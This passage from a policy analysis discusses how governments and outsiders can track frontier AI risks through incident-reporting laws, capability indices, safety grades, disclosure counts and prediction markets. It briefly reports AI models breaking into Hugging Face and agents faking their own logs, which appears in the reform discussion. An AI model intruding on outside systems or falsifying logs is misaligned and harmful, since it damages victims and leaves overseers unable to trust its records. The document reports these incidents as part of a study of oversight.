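A developer is better off financially reporting honestly if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from lying. If detection is certain, a $1 million fine deters lies worth less than $1 million. If the chance is 10%, it deters only lies worth less than $100,000. Even the smallest developer in the "large" category takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would gain more than the maximum fine by avoiding a one-day interruption to its business.

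Both states once considered heavier penalties. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. New York's was $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP, before the final law cut the first-offence maximum to $1 million. If a lie had a 10% chance of being detected, even a $30 million penalty would deter only lies worth less than $3 million to the developer.

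A developer caught lying could also lose business, because California's Attorney General has to sue to collect the fine, and the lawsuit would be public. If the scandal cost a developer $1 billion in lost business, a 10% chance of detection would deter lies worth up to about $100 million. Confidential filing also reduces the gain from hiding an incident, because an honest report to OES does not immediately alarm customers and investors. These two effects probably encourage honesty more than the fine does.

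The weakest part of enforcement is detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

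Outsiders can sometimes check published promises. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group could make its case by comparing public documents, but that method can't uncover incidents that a company hasn't reported. Illinois's audits may help uncover them if the auditors can search internal logs as well as read what the company gives them.

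Developers can fail to comply with a disclosure duty when there is no penalty, as happened in the EU. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish summaries of their training data, but the European Commission could not enforce this for the first year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. Several small open-source teams had. Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five summaries, and four passed. The large companies also had more trade secrets to protect and more reason to fear copyright lawsuits, so the missing penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

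### Why better detection raises the count

A yearly count of AI incidents, like the count of pilots' voluntary reports, can rise while the systems become safer if developers start to notice a larger share of their incidents.

A search through old records creates an even more misleading jump. Suppose a company has five incidents a year but notices none for three years. In the fourth year it searches all its logs and finds 20, and in the fifth it finds five more. The yearly counts by date of discovery are 0, 0, 0, 20 and 5, which look like a crisis followed by a recovery, even though five incidents occurred every year.

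Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic had gone back through its test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes other developers quickly finding similar incidents that they had not discovered or disclosed before. The true number of incidents may also have risen because models were becoming more capable, but the cluster of announcements cannot show by how much.

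SB 53's form has a field for the date of each incident, so OES could group incidents by when they happened. The law does not require developers to report when they discovered an incident or how many test runs or logs they searched. OES would need both to show readers whether developers were finding problems faster and whether problems were becoming more common per run.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so OES could estimate how many go unreported by comparing their reports with developers' reports, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose developers report 12 incidents, outsiders report 8, and 4 are on both lists. Developers then reported half of the incidents that outsiders did. If they also reported half of all other incidents, the total is about 24. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about eight went unreported. The estimate is too low if both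 groups are more likely to notice conspicuous incidents, and with so few cases it would be very rough.

Under the current definition, though, the first report may contain no incidents. That could mean that developers had no serious failures, or that they had some but did not notice them, decided that they fell below the threshold, or broke the law by not reporting them. Readers who know about the Hugging Face breach would realize that a report of zero incidents does not mean that nothing happened that year.

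### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Under incident laws, a government learns about problems after they happen. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to learn about dangerous abilities earlier, based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. A company or researcher who finds that a model can, for example, help design a pathogen would tell a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to agencies and companies that could prepare a defense, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out.

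As proposed, the clearinghouse would warn governments and companies early, but not the public. It could produce a public signal later. For example, once defenders had responded, the coordinator could publish how many developers had reported a given capability and the month of the first report. That would reveal the deployment lag without exposing the details.

Vague definitions would be a problem here too, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that current definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. A company afraid of liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while a company unsure whether a safe harbour covered its report might send nothing.

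Kolt and colleagues say the recipient of such reports needs good security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They suggest that specialized agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, and that outside experts should see the safety information and advise on what to collect. Few agencies have all four traits. OES can receive reports securely, but SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. CAISI has the technical experience, but the order to pause its public reports in June 2026 casts doubt on its independence.

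### Proposals to widen the reporting laws

GovAI's brief recommends seven reforms, most of which address something that went wrong in 2026. Developers would have to report near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell which agent did what, which would help when agents fake their own logs. Independent investigators would examine cases that are serious enough. Developers would plan fixes, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

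The remaining reform is to pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. Hoefer explains that these may be necessary because a useful report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. Without some protection, company lawyers will make the reports as uninformative as the law allows, but too much protection could make it harder for a victim like Hugging Face to get compensation. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the report itself from use in court while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation.

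The Carnegie report is more favorable to SB 53 as it stands. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but can verify what they claim. The report still concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Lawmakers will learn little if the reporting threshold is so high that OES receives almost no reports.

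The federal government is also moving toward mandatory reporting, at least in tone. In October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules a month earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

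*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would extend disclosure beyond incidents. Companies would have to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. This is the information that SB 53's internal-use summaries are most likely to contain, but the federal government could compare it across companies and combine it. Differing definitions and the risk of leaks to rivals would be obstacles, as they are for any pooled measure of automation.

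Industry groups have objected to the whole approach. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The 2026 breaches have weakened that objection, since Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion.

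Matias and Zhang raise a more lasting problem, which is that the laws apply only to frontier developers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models but does not require it, and a person who downloads an open model and adapts it at home has no duty to report anything. Even complete reports from every frontier developer would therefore miss some of the danger, and the part they miss will grow as downloadable models catch up with the frontier models of a year or two earlier.

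## Indices and markets built from outside the companies

Without waiting for a developer to report or asking its permission, outsiders can test the models on sale, grade what companies publish and bet on what will happen next. But they can use only information that has already left the company through a product, a document or an employee.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to 100%, and a score on one test can't be compared directly with a score on another. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that have taken several of the same tests, and it rates a model higher for doing well on the hard ones.

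Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model rated 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model rated 150 should score 59% and 72%.

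Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In November 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5.

Older tests barely distinguish models at this level. By the formula, a model rated 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and one rated 174 should score 99.8%. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%, so it has to keep adding harder tests.

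The adjustments correct for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four choices per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 40% counts as 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had a 43% error rate, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. If 43% of a test's questions are faulty, the best possible score is 57%, which counts as 100%.

A single scale also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. The post therefore uses four scales. These differences matter a great deal to a government worried about one dangerous skill, because a model that suddenly became much better only at cyberattacks would barely move the combined number.

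The index can rate only models that have scores, which in practice means models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI uses developers' own figures for 14 benchmarks, so a developer could supply some scores for an unreleased model. But most of the 14 are old tests that are now too easy for the best models, and developers don't have to take part.

Outsiders can still make a rough guess about unreleased models. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best public score had been rising by about 14 points a year. With a deployment lag of two and a half months, the best internal model would be about 3 points ahead of the best public one, or about 6 if the pace has doubled. That would put the best internal score at around 177 to 180 when Fable 5.2 came out. However, both the lag and the doubling come from METR's work inside Anthropic, and outsiders would otherwise have had to guess them.

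*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method partly as a way to detect sudden accelerations, including any caused by AI automating AI research. The method would detect them late because of the deployment lag.

### Grading safety practices

Twice a year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. Seven independent experts graded the companies in six domains, each expert covering the domains closest to their field. The institute counted an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

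The institute also sent every company a survey of 35 questions, including three on internal deployment.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
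| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered all scored higher than the four that did not, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. The experts use public evidence to grade companies that did not answer. Answering is also one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If the experts gave those ten equal weight, answering could add at most about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would be enough to explain Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, but only a small part of the gap between the averages. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, or the experts may give higher scores because they learn about good practices from the answers.

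xAI illustrates the difficulty. It had answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have become worse, or the experts may simply have had less to read. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

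Converting scores to letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but a score 0.02 higher would have kept it at C+.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. The experts therefore gave Anthropic the highest grade without knowing about a January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August. They also graded OpenAI weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. An outside panel can judge the precautions a company describes, but it has little chance of finding failures the company has not noticed or disclosed.

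### Counting disclosures

Grading disclosure itself is simpler. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though changes in the questions and in the group of companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A high score does not mean a company's models are safe, since a company could fully document a dangerous one. IBM is also not one of the developers whose unreleased models worry governments most.

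The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, The Indian Express reported. Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The firm did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

The count misses any tests the companies ran privately, and it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. A company that published results for its five most popular models and nothing for 95 small variants would score 5%, even if the five had nearly all the users. SemiAnalysis did find that none of the major Chinese developers had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It gave no comparable figures for American companies, so readers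 can't tell from the count how far apart the two countries are.

In the theory of unraveling, readers should treat silence as bad news, but silence hardly distinguishes one model from another when more than 96% of releases have no published result. A count like this is more useful for pressuring an industry than for judging a particular model.

### How a price can pool information

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on an event. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a price of 60 cents on a contract that pays $1 is usually read as meaning that traders think the event has about a 60% chance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), which regulates these markets in the US, calls them "information aggregation vehicles".

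Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer's next model passes two capability thresholds, 50 cents if it passes one and nothing if it passes neither, and all three outcomes are equally likely. Ann knows that the model passed at least one, so she values the contract at 75 cents. Bob knows that it did not pass both, so he values it at 25 cents. When Ann offers to buy at 60 cents, Bob is eager to sell. Ann can infer that he has bad news, and Bob can infer from her offer that she has good news. As they adjust, the price moves toward 50 cents, the correct value, without either of them disclosing what they know.

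In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that market prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to obtain. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer has passed a threshold, it trades at 50 cents, and finding out the truth takes $20,000 of research. If the price jumped to $1 as soon as an informed trader began to buy, the trader would earn nothing from the research, so nobody would do it. The price has to stay below $1 long enough for the trader to recover the $20,000. A trader who can buy 100,000 contracts breaks even at an average price of 80 cents. If only 10,000 are for sale, the trader can earn at most $5,000 from them, so nobody does the research and the price stays at 50 cents.

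Trading on the two best-known exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, reached about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew figures in Banyan Hill's *The Future Is an Asset*. That total is little help with a question about AI unless enough people trade on that question.

Even a heavily traded share price can fail to reflect private information about a model. In October 2026 a shareholder sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, over statements in May and June that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026), the complaint alleges that Alphabet failed to disclose disappointing training results. It also alleges that the problem became public and moved the stock on July 16, when Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. If so, investors had lacked this information for up to eight weeks. No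 court has tested the allegations. Outsiders also couldn't easily infer one model's quality from Alphabet's share price, because the price depends on the rest of its business too.

### Company markets and manipulation

Employees already have information that outsiders would have to pay for, so a market among them should be able to pool it cheaply. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company. Despite having few traders and weak incentives, the markets improved on the companies' expert forecasts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Because that measure squares each error, a 25% reduction means the typical error shrank by about 13%.

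Google's prediction market had an optimistic bias, as do staff surveys about AI and productivity. But its biases generally shrank over time, as traders with more experience and better records bet against them. Surveys lack this correction because respondents lose nothing by being wrong every year. An AI developer could run a market among its staff and publish the prices. This would work best for questions that are settled every few weeks, but outsiders would again depend on the developer agreeing to publish.

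A developer might also try to manipulate a public market. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an extra reason to push the price up. Prices were no less accurate, because the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept offers.

This is encouraging, but the other traders could correct for the manipulation because it went in one direction. An AI developer could have reason to push the price either way, so traders would not know how to correct for it. The stakes are also far higher than in a laboratory. If the true chance that a developer has passed a danger threshold is 60%, and the developer wants to hold the price at 30 cents, it has to sell to everyone who wants to buy at that price, losing an average of 30 cents per contract. If others buy a million contracts, the manipulation costs $300,000, which is far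 less than the developer would gain if calmer regulators were worth $50 million to it.

### Employees who bet on AI releases

Some AI employees appear to have used public markets already. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

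The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI events. In one case, 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The timing does not prove that the traders worked for OpenAI.

In May 2026 prosecutors brought the first criminal case against an employee of a leading AI developer, charging Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with using confidential data to bet on Google-related questions. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The case did not involve an AI release, and many of the bets were on which people Google would list as the most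 searched of the year. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that he allegedly bet hundreds of dollars on the singer D4vd, who came first, when the market gave D4vd only a slim chance.

No one watching that price would have learned what Spagnuolo allegedly knew. An insider makes more money by buying before the price moves, so they have a reason to trade quietly. As a result, the public gets less warning from prices than the insider's knowledge would allow.

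The AI bets also concerned launch dates, which OpenAI was about to reveal anyway. A few hours' or days' notice of a browser or a new model is of little use to a government. Prices on release contracts can even mislead people about capabilities. A contract on whether Anthropic would release Model 2 by the end of the year should have traded near zero once the company said it had no plan to do so, just as a contract on a model that never worked would have.

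### Rules against insider trading

Insider trading law fits these markets awkwardly. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the classical theory rests on an insider's duty to a company's shareholders, but a contract on a launch date has no shareholders. The alternative, misappropriation theory, makes it wrong to misuse information that belongs to someone else. The charges against Spagnuolo take this form, since prosecutors say he violated duties he owed to Google.

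Companies have been slow to write their own rules. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, and few had explicit policies. OpenAI was an exception, since it had updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information before it fired the employee. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from any bet connected to the company. A complete ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what an employee knew.

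The exchanges also tightened their rules in 2026. In March, Polymarket banned trades based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trades by people with authority or influence over the outcome. A critic quoted in CBS News' *Polymarket buckles down on insider trading after scrutiny over suspiciously timed bets* doubted that an exchange could police itself. In June, Kalshi began scoring new markets for the risk of insider trading. Customers must state their employer before they trade in a high-risk market, and Kalshi bars those it presumes to be insiders. Kalshi said its new screening tools had stopped at least 100 potential insider trades, as Sweet (2026) reported in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets*.

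The CFTC followed in November with permanent data-reporting rules for many of these contracts, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. The rules come with guidance on information that identifies traders, and some requirements will not apply until at least July 2027, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

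The better the rules that keep insiders from trading work, the less private information reaches the price. A market without insiders can still combine the opinions of well-informed outsiders, but it can't reveal what only the developer's staff know. There are still good reasons for the rules. Outsiders who keep losing to insiders will stop trading, which makes the market less liquid, and a manager who has bet against a launch has a reason to delay it.

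### Betting on risk

A different problem with a contract on catastrophe is that the winners may be unable to collect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a global catastrophe within a year, the true chance is 10%, and only one in five such catastrophes would leave money worth having. Traders on either side can ignore the 8% of cases in which money would be worthless. That leaves a 2% chance of collecting and a 90% chance of no catastrophe, so a fair price is 2/92 of a dollar, or about 2.2 cents. A reader who took the price as the probability would put the risk at less than a quarter of its true size. If money were worthless after every catastrophe, the fair price would be zero however high the risk.

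Distant events cause an error in the other direction. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster within ten years trades at 10 cents, but the true chance is 5% and money would keep its value after the disaster. A trader can pay 90 cents for the opposite contract, which has a 95% chance of paying $1. The expected gain is 5.6% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year. If a bank account pays 5% a year, traders would do better to leave their money there than to correct the price. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds, but it could not make a payout worth collecting after a catastrophe. Since the two errors push the price in opposite directions by unknown amounts, a reader can't simply adjust the price to get the true risk.

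Some questions may never be resolved, such as whether an unreleased model could have helped build a weapon. Interest rates offer an indirect measure of risk that does not depend on settling a bet. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people have less reason to save if they expect either to become much richer or to die soon. Lower saving raises inflation-adjusted interest rates. In a simple version of their model, the rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%.

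Growth of 4% with no chance of extinction would also raise the rate to 5%, so a high rate doesn't show whether investors expect a boom or a disaster. Government borrowing and other factors also affect the rate. A low rate is some evidence that investors don't expect either outcome soon, but investors who lack the developers' private information could be wrong about both.

Markets are better suited to questions that will be answered within a few months. Traders could bet on whether METR's next estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up will exceed 2.5, whether California's first summary of critical safety incidents will contain any, or whether a model will reach 185 on Epoch AI's index by a given date. The prices could give governments early warning of the figures and show which results would surprise informed outsiders. METR and California would still need the developers' private information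 to settle the first two bets.
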